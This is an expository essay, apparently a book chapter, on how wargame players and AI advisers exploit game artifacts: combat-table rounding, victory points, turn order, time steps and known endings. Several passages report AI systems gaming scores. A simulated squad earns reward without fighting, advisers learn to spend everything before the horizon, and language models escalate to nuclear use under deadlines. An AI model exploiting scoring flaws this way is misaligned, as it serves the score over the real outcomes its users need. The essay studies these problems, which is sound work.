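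A forecast of this kind is also scored against the game's outcomes rather than those of a real war. Suppose that night strikes succeed 60 per cent of the time in reality, but the game's outdated program gives them a 25 per cent chance. An adviser that forecasts 25 per cent would average a score of about 0.19, where lower is better, while one that correctly forecasts 60 per cent would average 0.31. The accurate adviser would do worse than one that always forecasts 50 per cent, and training on the score would lead it to repeat the program's mistake.

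## Winning through combat tables and victory points

A player who accepts the scenario can still win by treating the exercise as arithmetic. Dunnigan recommends this to board wargame hobbyists. He wants them to look at the terrain effects chart and the combat results table before they study the rules. They should then "crack the system" by noting the peculiarities that govern the flow of play. In the combat table, they should find the break point, the column above which the odds favour the attacker. Most tables divide the attacker's strength by the defender's, and in these the break point is usually the 3-to-1 column.

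Some of this works in war too, such as massing strength against a weak point. But a player who studies the combat table closely enough will also learn things that have nothing to do with fighting.

### What one strength point is worth

Combat tables that use ratios usually round them down. In an invented table, an attack at 2 to 1 wins on three of the six die rolls and an attack at 3 to 1 wins on five. Against a defender with a strength of 10, an attacker with a strength of 29 has the same chance of winning as one with a strength of 20, because 2.9 rounds down to 2. A thirtieth point raises that chance from 50 to 83 per cent.

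That thirtieth point might be a supply company with a strength of one. In the game, adding its drivers and clerks to the assault helps more than adding nine points of infantry to a force of 20, though no commander would expect that of them.

A designer could remove the jump by interpolating, which means reading the chance in proportion between the two columns.

| Attacker's strength (defender has 10) | Column after rounding down | Chance of winning | Chance with interpolation |
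|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 25 | 2 to 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 29 | 2 to 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 30 | 3 to 1 | 83% | 83% |

With interpolation, the thirtieth point adds about three percentage points instead of 33. The rest of its value comes from the rounding.

The rounding also affects larger decisions. Suppose the player has 50 points to divide between attacks on two such defenders. Two attacks of 25 win one battle on average, while attacks of 30 and 20 win 1.33. With interpolation, both splits win 1.33 on average, so the uneven split's advantage comes entirely from the rounding. That makes it an exploit, even though it looks like a lesson in concentrating force.

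### How real tables differ

The steps in published tables vary in size. *Combat Resolution*, a chapter by the designer of the board game *Rostov '41*, includes a sample table for a six-sided die. At odds of 2 to 1, four of the six rolls drive back or destroy the defender without loss to the attacker, and one forces the attacker to retreat. At 3 to 1, five rolls drive back or destroy the defender without loss to the attacker, and none forces the attacker to retreat.

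The designer says he has no formula for such a table. He fills in a spreadsheet until the results look right to him, then changes them after test games. He left the destruction of the attacker out of the even-odds column because otherwise players would wait for 2-to-1 odds and the game would stall. He adds that real commanders often attacked at even odds. Still, a player who has read the table knows that such an attack cannot destroy his force, which no real commander could know.

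How a force is divided into counters can also affect its losses. Lawrence (2020), in *Force Ratios and CRTs*, describes an early table from the board-game publisher Avalon Hill with a result called an exchange, in which the defender loses everything and the attacker must remove at least as much strength. If one unit of strength 7 attacks a unit of strength 3 and the result is an exchange, both are removed. An attacker with what Lawrence calls the right "spare change", here a 4 and a 3, gives up only the 3.

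Designers know about these habits. In *Odds and Ends*, Tom Russell describes the frustration of gathering 20 points against 7 and getting only 2 to 1, which he says can lead to "tedious and gamey factor-counting". Some games round to the nearest whole number instead of rounding down, so 20 or 18 against 7 counts as 3 to 1. Russell thinks this prevents the counting if players also have limited information about the enemy. The limited information probably matters more than the rounding. In the invented table above, rounding to the nearest number would only move the jump from 30 points to 25, and a player who knew the defender's strength could aim for 25 just as easily.

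Russell also shows that rounding can be a deliberate part of the model. Rounding down expresses a designer's belief that combat favours the defender. In his own game about the Franco-Prussian War, the French round up when they attack and the Germans round down, because the French army looked better on paper than it proved to be.

Tables that subtract one strength from the other avoid ratios, but they still have steps if a column covers several differences, as in the Metz game. In its second turn, one American attack has an advantage of 15 and another has 11. Dunnigan resolves both from the +10 column, then shifts both to +5 because the defenders are in fortifications. Four points of strength in the larger attack therefore have no effect.

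### The 3-to-1 line and the record of 1944

Lawrence, who directs the Dupuy Institute, a research organisation that collects historical data on combat, compares the Avalon Hill table with 116 division-level engagements in Western Europe in 1944. In the game, an attacker at even odds has one chance in three, and an attacker at 3 to 1 always wins, though an exchange can make the win a costly one. The historical attacks went as follows:

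| Force ratio | Engagements | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 1.01 | 5 | 100% |
| 1.15 to 1.88 | 48 | 21% |
| 1.95 to 2.56 | 21 | 10% |
| 2.71 and above | 42 | 0% |

A table that rounds ratios down would put every attack in the second row into the even-odds column. Two thirds of them would fail in the Avalon Hill game, whereas only about a fifth did in 1944. Attacks also succeeded more often as the ratio rose towards 3 to 1, with no sudden change at 3 to 1 itself. The sharpest change was close to even strength, but the evidence for it comes from only five engagements.

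These figures do not give the odds for an arbitrary attack, because commanders choose when to attack, and one who goes ahead with a slight advantage in numbers may know that the defenders are tired or badly placed. All the cases also come from one theatre in one year. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that an attack becomes safe at exactly 3 to 1. A player may be right to wait a turn for the thirtieth strength point, but in 1944 the same delay would probably have gained little, and the defenders would have had another day to dig in.

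### Gamer mode

Victory points can distort play in a similar way, because a player can collect them without considering what they represent. The best evidence comes from Frank's research on gamer mode among Swedish officer cadets. His doctoral thesis, *Gamer Mode* (Frank, 2015), describes players in this state as rational under the rules but irrational in the situation they are training for.

In *Gaming the Game* (2012), Frank observed 40 cadets in a wargame and analysed three sessions closely. He found gamer mode in all three, mostly near the end, when players no longer had to face the consequences of their decisions. In one case, cadets used supply companies to form a wall against the enemy. Cadets also searched for the map cells that carried victory points.

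A supply company's counter can obstruct the enemy like any other counter. A real supply company brings up ammunition and fuel, and the fighting units will soon be in trouble without it. A desperate commander might still use one to block a road. The wall of counters was an exploit to the extent that it held up the enemy for longer than real supply troops could have, or that losing the counters hurt the player less than losing the supply companies would have hurt a real battalion.

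Pursuing map cells for their victory points has a similar flaw. A designer may assign points to a hill because it overlooks a road that the attacker needs. If the fighting moves elsewhere, the hill loses its military value, but a player who sends a company there on the last turn still collects the points.

Three sessions are enough to show that gamer mode can occur among people training to be officers, but not how common it is or what causes it.

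### The artillery battalion at Monte Cassino

Frank's 2011 study of unexpected battle results looks at one possible cause, a loss of faith in the game. The study's 81 cadets planned the operation on paper maps before playing it in the computer game *The Operational Art of War*. In the scenario, a NATO force advances towards Monte Cassino in Italy and an opposing force of similar strength tries to stop it. Teams of two or three cadets played each other for eight turns. They played three rounds and changed sides between rounds.

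The recordings totalled more than 440 hours. Frank left out the first round, because he expected beginners' mistakes, and looked for sessions in which at least one unit had been wiped out. He analysed five of these in detail, covering 11 cadets and 20 hours. Although he had chosen sessions where trouble was likely, he found no more than three events that visibly changed how a team played.

One of them happened to two cadets he calls Larry and Moe, who were losing as the defenders. In the sixth turn, Larry opened the file with the enemy's latest moves and saw that a small reconnaissance troop had destroyed an entire artillery battalion, which he had placed far behind the front. The screen showed his side's position as a significant defeat.

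Larry's complaint was justified. When Frank replayed the attack, the battalion vanished every time. The scenario's designers had given the battalion too few protective units because they didn't expect a player to attack with reconnaissance troops or the guns to come under direct fire. The attack succeeded only because of that gap in the data, so it was an exploit.

Twenty minutes later, Larry was planning to use his own reconnaissance troops, saying they apparently had "superpowers". He had learned from the loss of the battalion which units to use, but had not tried to find out why it was lost. After another ten minutes the screen showed a draw, and in the last turn he and Moe took whatever points they could still reach. When another cadet told them they were winning, Larry answered that "in the end we are just playing for the points" and called it all ridiculous. His side won a minor victory.

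A second team reacted very differently after losing all its vital manoeuvre units in a bold attack. Frank could not reproduce this result, so it was probably a freak roll, but the game had warned the three cadets beforehand that their chances were very poor. They did not blame the game. With no instructor nearby, they compared the attack with an earlier round, in which they had struck the same kind of enemy while it was spread out, and concluded that this time the enemy units had been close enough to support each other. They also allowed for bad luck and decided they should have dug in.

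An unexpected loss can lead players to give up on the game or to think harder about tactics. Frank suggests that their reaction may depend on how plausible the loss seems to them. Teams that won surprising victories did not change how they played, look for an explanation or question the game's calculations.

### Playing with and without points

In his thesis, Frank suggests a second possible cause, the explicit rewards or victory conditions in the game. He tested this in an experiment published in 2014, randomly assigning teams from a class of 81 cadets to play with or without victory points. The Monte Cassino exercise also had a class of 81 and three rounds, so the measurements and the recordings probably come from the same cadets.

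Both groups had the same orders, and Frank's only change was to give one group points. The points matched the mission, so a cadet who chased them was still pursuing what his orders told him to pursue. This makes the experiment more interesting than one in which the points lure players away from their task.

He measured unit health, a score that is lower when units are in worse condition. For support units, the averages were:

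| Round | With points | Without points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 1.42 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.34 | 0.29 |

In every round, support units were in worse condition in the group with points, by a fifth to a quarter. For all units together, the difference was statistically significant only in the third round.

The result for support units is more convincing. It was in the same direction in all three rounds and fits the earlier account of the supply companies, but the same class played every round, so these were not three separate experiments. The result for all units is weaker because, even if points made no difference, three independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would produce at least one significant result about 14 per cent of the time. The sample was also small, with at most 40 teams of two or three cadets.

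The health of support units also fell from round to round in the group without points, but even in the third round it was better than the other group's had been in the first. Both groups may have learned to treat their support units as expendable, or they may have fought harder as they got to know the game. The decline suggests that removing the points would not entirely remove the behaviour, which agrees with the thesis's conclusion that gamer mode is a natural way for students to approach a game.

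### What unit health can prove

Because Frank assigned the teams at random, skill and temperament should have been roughly equal between the groups. The points are therefore a good explanation for the difference in health. It is less certain that they worked by putting cadets into gamer mode.

Unit health measures only damage, so it can't be used to tell why a player accepted that damage. A commander may be right to lose a supply company if that saves the battalion, and points that match the mission could have made the cadets more determined to carry it out. In a duel, some of the damage may also come from more aggressive play by the other side.

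The measure also does not show that the plans were worse as plans for a war. To show that, Frank would have needed to make losing support units as damaging in the game as it would be in reality, and then see whether the cadets with points still did well. The scenario gives some reason to expect they would not. Its orders described the advance on Monte Cassino as preparation for a later move on Rome, and a NATO force that had used up its support units would have been in a poor state to continue.

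The experiment covered the whole class but did not record anyone's reasons. In the recordings, Larry said outright that he was playing for the points and had stopped taking the game seriously, but he was only one cadet and had just had a bad shock.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since. *Educational Wargaming in Higher Education* (Bennerstedt and Sjöblom, 2026) reviews fifteen empirical studies published between 2014 and 2024. Many reported that students had learned something, but the reviewers found that the methods for assessing learning were often inconsistent and limited. So the evidence that explicit points change how officers play still comes largely from one class of cadets.

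### In defence of playing to win

Frank concedes that gamer mode can foster resourcefulness and the will to win, which armies want in their officers. Larry and Moe were losing badly in the sixth turn but kept looking for something they could still gain. That habit is useful in a commander, even though they were looking for the wrong thing. Still, Frank considers gamer mode mainly harmful to learning, because students end up studying the game instead of tactics.

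Alme and Hvidsten (2022), in *To Learn or not to Learn*, go further in defending such play. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, they distinguish a mode of experience during the game from one of reflection afterwards. They argue that the supposed problems of educational wargames are harmless or even desirable during play, because students need them to become fully absorbed. In their view, learning suffers only if students fail to switch to reflection in the debrief. They disagree with Frank about whether the behaviour he measured does any harm, but their argument rests on earlier research, interviews and their own experience of running wargames, so it does not contradict his measurements.

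Frank had already given a reason to doubt that a debrief is enough. Once players lose faith in the game, they play the remaining turns differently, and a discussion afterwards cannot make up for those turns. He prefers that an instructor explain a strange result as soon as it happens. Half an hour of grabbing points may do little harm if the exercise is meant to expose cadets to competition and pressure, but it is wasted if they are meant to practise commanding a battalion.

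Instructors sometimes step in during play. *Pleasure Under Pressure* (Sjöblom and Bennerstedt, 2026) draws on about 80 hours of recordings of naval wargaming in the Swedish officer programme. Players used laughter to present competitive moves as clever or light-hearted, and instructors either joined in or held back to steer them towards the exercise's professional purpose.

These arguments all concern what the player learns. They do not help a staff that adopts a plan because it scored well, since a debrief can correct a student's beliefs without improving the plan. A debrief could expose the exploit, but only if somebody asks why the plan won, and in the sessions Frank analysed the winners never asked.

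## Using turn order and time steps to gain an impossible tempo

A wargame's sequence of play determines when a player may move and how much he knows by then. In war both sides watch, decide and move all the time, and some units are always late. A game has to pause so that players can think and somebody can work out the results, and each way of pausing gives players some knowledge or freedom that no commander has.

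### Turns, written orders and activations

With alternating turns, as in *The Drive on Metz*, one side stands still while the other moves. Each turn in that game represents a day, so the American player can finish marching a regiment around a flank before any German unit reacts. He can also coordinate his units perfectly, because he can check that the others are where he wants them before placing the last one. In some games, players roll dice every turn to decide who goes first, so a player who goes second in one turn and first in the next moves twice in a row.

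Other games have both players write their orders in secret and carry them out together. Neither player can wait to see the other's move, but both are stuck with their orders until the turn ends. Suppose a turn lasts a day and one player orders a morning raid on a supply depot, with the raiders back behind their own lines by evening. The defender wrote his orders before the raid began, so he can't send anyone after the raiders. In a real war, they would have to expect pursuit within the hour.

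With alternating activations, one side acts with a single unit or group, then the other side does the same. In the board game *Panzer Grenadier*, for instance, activated units can either move or fire, according to the players' site PG-HQ. Each side can react much sooner, but the number of groups starts to matter. Suppose each group acts once per turn, and one side has six groups while the other has three. The side with six can use its first three activations on unimportant groups, wait until every enemy group has acted, and then make its three important moves, knowing that the enemy can't reply until the next turn. No commander in the field has that knowledge. A side could gain the same advantage by splitting the same troops into more groups.

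### Passing a gun between two checks

The length of a time step matters as well as the order of play. Suppose a gun covers hexes 1 to 5 of a road, and an enemy column drives from hex 0 to hex 6 in one turn. If the rules check for fire only at the end of a move, the gun never fires, even though the column drove through all five hexes it covers. Video game programmers call this fault tunnelling, as when a fast bullet is in front of a wall in one frame and behind it in the next.

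Suppose the gun has a 20 per cent chance of stopping the column at each check in a covered hex.

| When the game checks for fire | Hexes checked | Chance of stopping the column |
|---|---|---|
| After the whole move | 6 | 0% |
| After each half of the move | 3, 6 | 20% |
| After each third | 2, 4, 6 | 36% |
| After every hex | 1 to 6 | 67% |

The column is equally exposed in every row. A real column might also rush past a gun, and its speed would give it some protection, but not the complete safety of the first row.

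Halving the time step reduces the loophole but doesn't close it, because a column that moves three hexes per step can still slip past a gun that covers only two. Shorter steps also have side effects. A gun that fires once per step fires twice as often, so it does twice as much damage to a stationary target unless the designer halves the effect of each shot. An infantry company that moved one hex per step has to move half a hex. Players can also change their orders twice as often, possibly faster than a real headquarters could.

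The other common remedy is opportunity fire, which lets a unit shoot during the enemy's move. The designer then has to decide how often a unit may do this. In *Opp. Fire* (2015), an online discussion of the *Panzer Grenadier* rules, one player explains that a unit may normally make two such attacks per turn. Under that limit the attacker can send a truck down the road first. If the gun fires twice at the truck, the rule stops it from firing again and the column behind passes safely. If the defender saves both attacks for the column, the rule forces him to let the truck through.

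Removing the limit causes the opposite problem. *Optional/Variant Rule for all Blood and Steel Games* lets an undisrupted unit make as many opportunity attacks as the enemy's moves allow. The gun could then fire 50 times in one turn if ten companies drove past it one at a time, each through five hexes it covers, but only five times if they moved as a single stack. A real gun crew has limited time and ammunition, however the enemy arranges his counters. A computer can deduct the time and ammunition each shot uses, but doing this by hand is tedious.

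### A clock that gives a warning

In NAVTAG, the training game in which a naval officer kept his radars off until the turns shortened from two minutes to 30 seconds, the clock itself gave away information. Changing the step is a sensible economy, since two minutes of empty sea need little attention and a missile attack needs a lot. Weuve and colleagues expect a game's controllers to prevent physically unrealistic actions, but that would not have helped here, because switching on a radar and firing at missiles is perfectly realistic. A controller would have had to ask why the officer did it at that moment. (The officer's last post before he retired was in the Naval War College's wargaming department.)

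False alarms would only partly solve the problem. Suppose missiles are in flight during five of every 100 two-minute periods, and the program also switches to short turns in 15 quiet periods chosen at random. Missiles are then in flight in only a quarter of the periods with short turns. But they are never in flight during a long turn, so the officer can safely keep his radars off for 80 periods and turn them on for the other 20.

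Using 30-second turns throughout would remove the signal but quadruple the number of turns in the quiet periods. The program could instead calculate in short steps and let the players act only every two minutes. That would also remove the signal, but a captain might have to watch a missile approach for almost two minutes before he could respond, a handicap no real captain has.

Variable time steps can also make the future too predictable. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes a program that calculates how long a fight lasts by dividing the length of the combat area by a rate of advance, taken from a table based on the types of unit and their relative strength. If the area is four kilometres long and the rate is eight kilometres a day, the fight lasts 12 hours. A planner who knows the table could send a reserve to arrive in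 the thirteenth hour, neither idle nor late. A commander who could only guess that the fight would last between eight hours and two days would have to send the reserve early or risk a gap.

### Time jumps

Professional games often skip days or weeks of the scenario. In the essay appended to the study by Weuve and colleagues, Rubel contrasts these games with chess, which continues until there is a result. Games at the US Department of Defense run for a fixed time, perhaps three days, or two or three weeks for the larger ones. When play falls behind, the director can end the game before it has met all its objectives or skip ahead to a later phase. Rubel says directors almost always skip ahead.

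The umpires then have to assume many decisions the players would have made in the missing period. The next round starts from a distorted situation, and Rubel thinks the game becomes a story the umpires tell. He finds this acknowledged rarely, if ever, in game reports.

Players who know when a time jump is coming can exploit it. Suppose Blue captures a port with two days of fuel left, and the next move begins ten days later. The umpires assume that tankers have arrived in the meantime, so Blue's staff never has to choose between escorting the tankers and supporting the troops ashore, or decide what to do when the first tanker sinks. A player who expects the jump can therefore plan an advance that uses up nearly all his fuel just before it, even though the same advance would otherwise stop on the third day.

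Many organisers divide the game into vignettes, separate episodes whose starting conditions they set in advance. This gets everyone to the final phase on time, but Rubel says it mostly produces discussions in which no real game events occur. He would rather institutions let some games stop early and schedule follow-on games that begin where the earlier ones ended. They could also spread their objectives over a year's games. Both approaches take more time per objective, which he accepts because he thinks finishing on schedule doesn't make bad results any better.

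### Speed limits for a machine player

A game without turns favors whoever can act fastest, even though neither side has to stand still while the other moves. The best-known attempt to limit a machine's speed involves *StarCraft II*, a video game in which players build bases and command armies in real time. Earlier programs for the *StarCraft* games could execute tens of thousands of actions per minute or view the whole map at once. Professional players make more than 300 actions per minute, according to Scientific American.

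DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat professional players in matches made public in January 2019. DeepMind attributed the wins to the program's decisions, not its clicking speed, and its average rate was fairly low. But Mein-MMO's *Google’s AI defeats professionals in Starcraft 2, but it has cheated* reported a critic's finding that it reached up to 1,500 actions per minute in bursts of a few seconds. Such bursts can decide a battle but are not visible in an average.

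For the version it tested later that year, DeepMind consulted professional players and the game's publisher about the limits. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the designers of *StarCraft* had human limits in mind, so removing them "changes the nature of the game". AlphaStar could execute at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, and it saw the map through a movable camera view, as humans do. It acted about 110 milliseconds after each observation and had to decide in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later. With these limits it still ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated human players.

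Twenty-two actions in five seconds is 264 per minute, though according to the paper this count does not convert neatly into the game's own measure. The five-second window also acts as another time step. Because the game advances every 45 milliseconds, a program acting at every step could use all 22 actions in one second and then wait for four. AlphaStar apparently did nothing so extreme, since Vinyals and colleagues report peak rates well below those of humans.

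They also trained versions with tighter and looser limits, in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up. Tighter limits made the program weaker, as expected, but they were surprised to find that looser limits did too. They tentatively suggest that the faster program spent its training on perfecting how it handled individual units and learned less varied strategies. If so, an impossible tempo can narrow what a program learns as well as inflate its score.

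It is harder to settle whether the limits made the contest fair. DeepMind (2019) said AlphaStar played under the same conditions as humans, but AlphaStar could select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* argues that a comparison has to account for mouse accuracy, camera use and the difference between combat actions and other clicks, as well as the number of actions.

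### Charging for thinking time

Language models have the opposite difficulty, because the best answers often take them longest. A turn-based exercise ignores the delay. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, had models play the same wargame, on a grid of 15 by 15 hexes, with unlimited time to think and then in real time. The "Thinking" models in the table reason at length before they act:

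| Model | Games won, turn-based | Games won, real-time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 100% | 21% |
| GLM-4.6 | 71% | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 23% | 73% |

The models faced a different set of opponents in each mode, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. But the two Qwen models, variants of the same system, swapped order between the modes. In a separate comparison, the Instruct version made 492 actions per game and the Thinking version made 95.

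Neither column shows which model would give a general the best advice. The turn-based game pauses the war while the model thinks. The real-time game penalises every second of thinking, but the size of the penalty depends on how fast the designers run the battle and on the computers running the model. Li and colleagues attribute part of GLM-4.6's success to its well-optimised servers.

The way a simulator accounts for decision time can create a loophole. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) compares two methods in a shooting game. In one, the game runs at 35 ticks per second without waiting for the program. In the other, a decision that takes *L* milliseconds makes the program repeat its previous action for ⌈*L*/Δ⌉ − 1 ticks, where Δ is the length of a tick and the brackets mean rounding up. At 35 ticks per second, Δ is about 28.6 milliseconds, so a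 28-millisecond decision causes no repeated action, while a 29-millisecond decision causes one tick of it. A developer who tuned a program to decide in just under one tick would gain from the rounding, much like the player who adds a supply company to reach 3 to 1.

A reward that a program receives at every time step can also distort tempo. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype that trains a simulated infantry squad to destroy an enemy squad. The simulator runs at 50 times normal speed because small units often have only about six hours to plan. This use of speed is legitimate because the training takes place before the battle. Training finished in under four hours, but none of the five versions fought well enough to meet Corbett's standard for success.

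The squad earned 5 points for destroying the enemy squad, 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed, and 0.002 for every decision that brought it closer to the enemy, in episodes of up to 5,000 steps. One version averaged 8.20 points while killing nobody. Corbett lists no other way to earn points, which implies that the squad averaged at least 4,100 such decisions per episode. Because the reward was for each decision rather than each metre, a slow approach earned more than a fast one. Corbett blames the failure on training that settled too early on mediocre routes. The reward for each decision may have made those routes attractive, but the experiments did not test this.

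In a real headquarters, the adviser's thinking time may be a small part of the delay. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that cyber operations are often much slower than their fastest technical steps, because people and bureaucracies have to weigh operational and strategic concerns. If one adviser answers in five seconds and another in five minutes, an exercise that carries out advice immediately allows the first adviser 60 times as many decisions per day. If approving and sending each order takes 40 minutes, that lead shrinks to about 12 per cent. The US Navy's Global game of 2000 removed much of the delay at the top, which helped Blue to strike first.

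Handing more decisions to machines would shorten the 40 minutes, and the same paper predicts that fear of a faster adversary will push organisations to do this. It says even full delegation probably wouldn't remove the delay, because somebody would still have to find out what the people affected want, and those people may disagree or may never have said.

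## Plans that ignore what happens after the last turn

Players take risks in wargames that they would not take with real forces, and Rubel gives three reasons. No lives are at stake. Depending on how much of the chain of command the game includes, a player may have no tactical commanders under him to protest when he endangers them needlessly. And because every game has a defined end or a set of victory conditions, players have no "tomorrow" to plan for after the last move.

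The absence of real casualties and angry subordinates can make a player reckless on any turn, but the absence of consequences after the game matters more as the end approaches. Rubel recalls that Blue players in the Cold War games often lost amphibious groups (ships carrying landing troops) because they left them in exposed positions. He connects this to the missing subordinates, since a real commander of those ships would have complained until somebody moved them. Blue suffered these losses during the game. If Blue had exposed the ships on the final turn, after Red's last chance to attack, they would have survived, and Blue would have kept whatever the position had gained.

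An exercise's score counts only what happens up to a certain point, called the horizon. A plan exploits the horizon if it gains something before that point in exchange for losses after it, and the conflict being modeled would continue past that point. Frank's cadets slipped into gamer mode mostly near the end of a session. They may have been reacting to the horizon, but players who are tired or losing can also stop caring late in a game.

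### Scheduled and natural endings

A chess player loses nothing by giving up his queen to force checkmate, because the game is over. But when a wargame stops on schedule, the forces on the map would usually still have battles to fight. Weuve and colleagues write that a game can fail because its scenario is too short to explore the results of what the players did. They also mention hobby games that define victory by comparison with history. The German player "wins" if Berlin holds out until October 1945, even if Germany's cities are in ruins, so he has no reason to save anything for November.

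Playing a game to its natural end removes the problem only if nothing important is left unresolved. If a player defeats one country by provoking a war with another, a game that ends with the first war leaves the second, perhaps larger, war out of the score.

Follow-on games can also discourage such plans. Gile's *Global War Game 2nd Series* (2004) describes the second series of the US Navy's Global games, which took up where the first series had ended, with a major war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and explored how a long war might go. If each game starts with the losses from the one before, players have a reason to limit their losses in every game except the last.

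### Reasoning back from the last turn

Game theorists solve a game with a known last turn by backward induction. They find the best move on the last turn, use its value to find the best move on the turn before, and continue back to the start. Let *V*ₜ(*s*) be the most points a player can still earn from turn *t* onwards with strength *s*. Then

*V*ₜ(*s*) = the maximum, over all possible moves, of (points earned on turn *t* + *V*ₜ₊₁(strength left afterwards)).

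If the game ends after turn *T* and the score counts only points, *V* is zero from turn *T* + 1 onwards, however much strength is left. On the last turn, a planner who maximises this sum should therefore give up any amount of strength for any gain in points, however small. His arithmetic is correct, but the sum leaves out what that strength could have done later.

The effect can begin well before the last turn. *A Game Theory Analysis of Tactical Air War* (Berkovitz and Dresher, 1959), a study for the American research institute RAND Corporation, models an air campaign in which each side divides its aircraft among three tasks at every strike. Counter-air missions destroy enemy aircraft, air defence weakens the enemy's counter-air missions, and only support for the ground troops adds to the payoff. *Allocation of Two Types of Aircraft in Tactical Air War*, a version with separate bombers and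 fighters, shows that the best play for both sides in the last strikes is to put everything into ground support.

An invented example without air defence shows why. Suppose an aircraft supporting ground troops earns its side one point per strike, while an aircraft attacking enemy airfields destroys 0.6 of an enemy aircraft on average. Both sides strike at the same moment, so an aircraft destroyed in one strike is missing only from later ones. Each side wants to finish as many points ahead as possible.

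| Strikes left after this one | Value of one aircraft in ground support | Value of one aircraft attacking airfields |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.92 |

With two strikes still to come, each enemy aircraft would earn the enemy two points, so destroying 0.6 of one is worth 1.2. With three to come, the aircraft would spend the first attacking airfields (worth 1.2) and the other two in ground support, for a total of 3.2 points, so destroying 0.6 of one is worth 1.92. Both sides should therefore attack airfields until two strikes remain and then switch to ground support.

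The switch away from airfields comes at the ninth strike in a game of ten and at the nineteenth in a game of 20. If the real campaign lasted for months, a staff that copied the winning plan would stop attacking airfields on a date set by the organisers' timetable.

### Putting a price on surviving strength

Suppose a player can launch an attack on the last turn that gains 10 points but uses up 60 points of strength. The game's score includes the 10 points but not the lost strength. If each point of strength would have been worth 0.3 points in the later campaign, the lost strength was worth 18 points, and the attack leaves the side 8 points worse off.

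Organisers can correct this by adding a terminal value to the score, which gives credit for whatever the player has left at the end. If each remaining point of strength adds *λ* to the score, the attack changes the score by 10 − 60*λ*, so it lowers the score when *λ* is above one sixth.

The points for withdrawing the SS regiment in Dunnigan's Metz game are a simple terminal value.

The right value for each point of strength is hard to set. If a point is really worth 0.1, the attack is a good one, with a net value of +4, but a score that uses 0.3 would show a loss of 8. An adviser trained on that score would learn to hoard troops that it ought to use. Organisers could estimate the value by playing the later campaign with different starting forces. If 100 extra points of strength bring 30 extra points of score, each point is worth 0.3, at least for a force of about that size, since a point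 is probably worth more in an army's last reserve than in its tenth division.

The terminal value also has to cover the enemy's strength. If the final attack destroys 40 points of enemy strength, also worth 0.3 each, it gains another 12 and the total goes from −8 to +4. If the score counted only Blue's losses, the attack would wrongly look like a mistake. Players can also exploit the terminal value itself. If it ignores supply and position, a surrounded force with no fuel counts as much as a fresh one, and a player can collect points for troops who would surrender the next morning.

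### Random and hidden endings

Another remedy is to keep players from knowing which turn is the last. Suppose the organisers roll dice after each turn and the game has a one-in-four chance of ending. Players can then expect three more turns on average, however long the game has lasted. If each surviving point of strength earns 0.1 points per turn, its expected value is 0.3 points. The attack again comes out at −8, and nobody has to assign a value to surviving strength.

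The chance of the game ending after each turn has to be low enough that the attack is no longer worthwhile, which in this example means below 37.5 per cent. At one in two, players can expect only one more turn, strength is worth 0.1, and the attack is still worthwhile. AI developers often get the same effect by discounting, which means giving later points less weight. For the expected score, a one-in-four chance of ending is equivalent to multiplying the value of points by three quarters for each turn of delay.

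A random end has practical drawbacks. Organisers who run a game only once face a one-in-four chance that it will end after the first turn. If they have booked the players for three days, everybody knows on the third afternoon that no more turns will follow, whatever the dice show. Organisers can instead fix the end and keep it secret, but an AI adviser that trains on thousands of games that all stop after turn eight can learn to use all its resources on that turn without anyone telling it the rule.

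Random endings fail completely if the game doesn't model the later period in which the losses would matter. Suppose the 60 points of strength are engineers whom the army will need for river crossings in the spring, and the game has no rivers or spring. The engineers then add nothing to the player's score on turn nine, or on turn 90 if the game lasts that long. The attack gains a net 10 points whichever turn is the last, so the player loses nothing by attacking early.

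A terminal value can still work here, because someone who knows about the river crossings can set it without writing rules for them. Random endings are better when the later turns are realistic but the organisers have no good way to estimate a terminal value.

### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) compared how language models played a wargame with and without a deadline. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, both leaders chose at the same time from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The side that chose the more aggressive option generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a lead of five points won the game immediately. Combat wore down both sides' forces, and an all-out nuclear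 exchange destroyed 70 per cent of conventional strength in a turn, but surviving forces did not count towards victory.

Payne ran 21 games. Nine were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won. The models knew the deadlines. Leaving out three games in which a model played a copy of itself, the wins were as follows:

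| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Only GPT-5.2, the most restrained of the three models in open-ended games, became much more aggressive in games with a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. Its average action rose from 78 to 200 on Payne's scale, where strategic nuclear war is 1,000. Claude's average rose only from 187 to 198, and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180.

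GPT-5.2's stated reasoning in one game closely follows the no-tomorrow argument. On turn 15 of a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind Claude and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It described nuclear use as extremely dangerous but preferable to certain defeat, ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

### How much the deadlines explain

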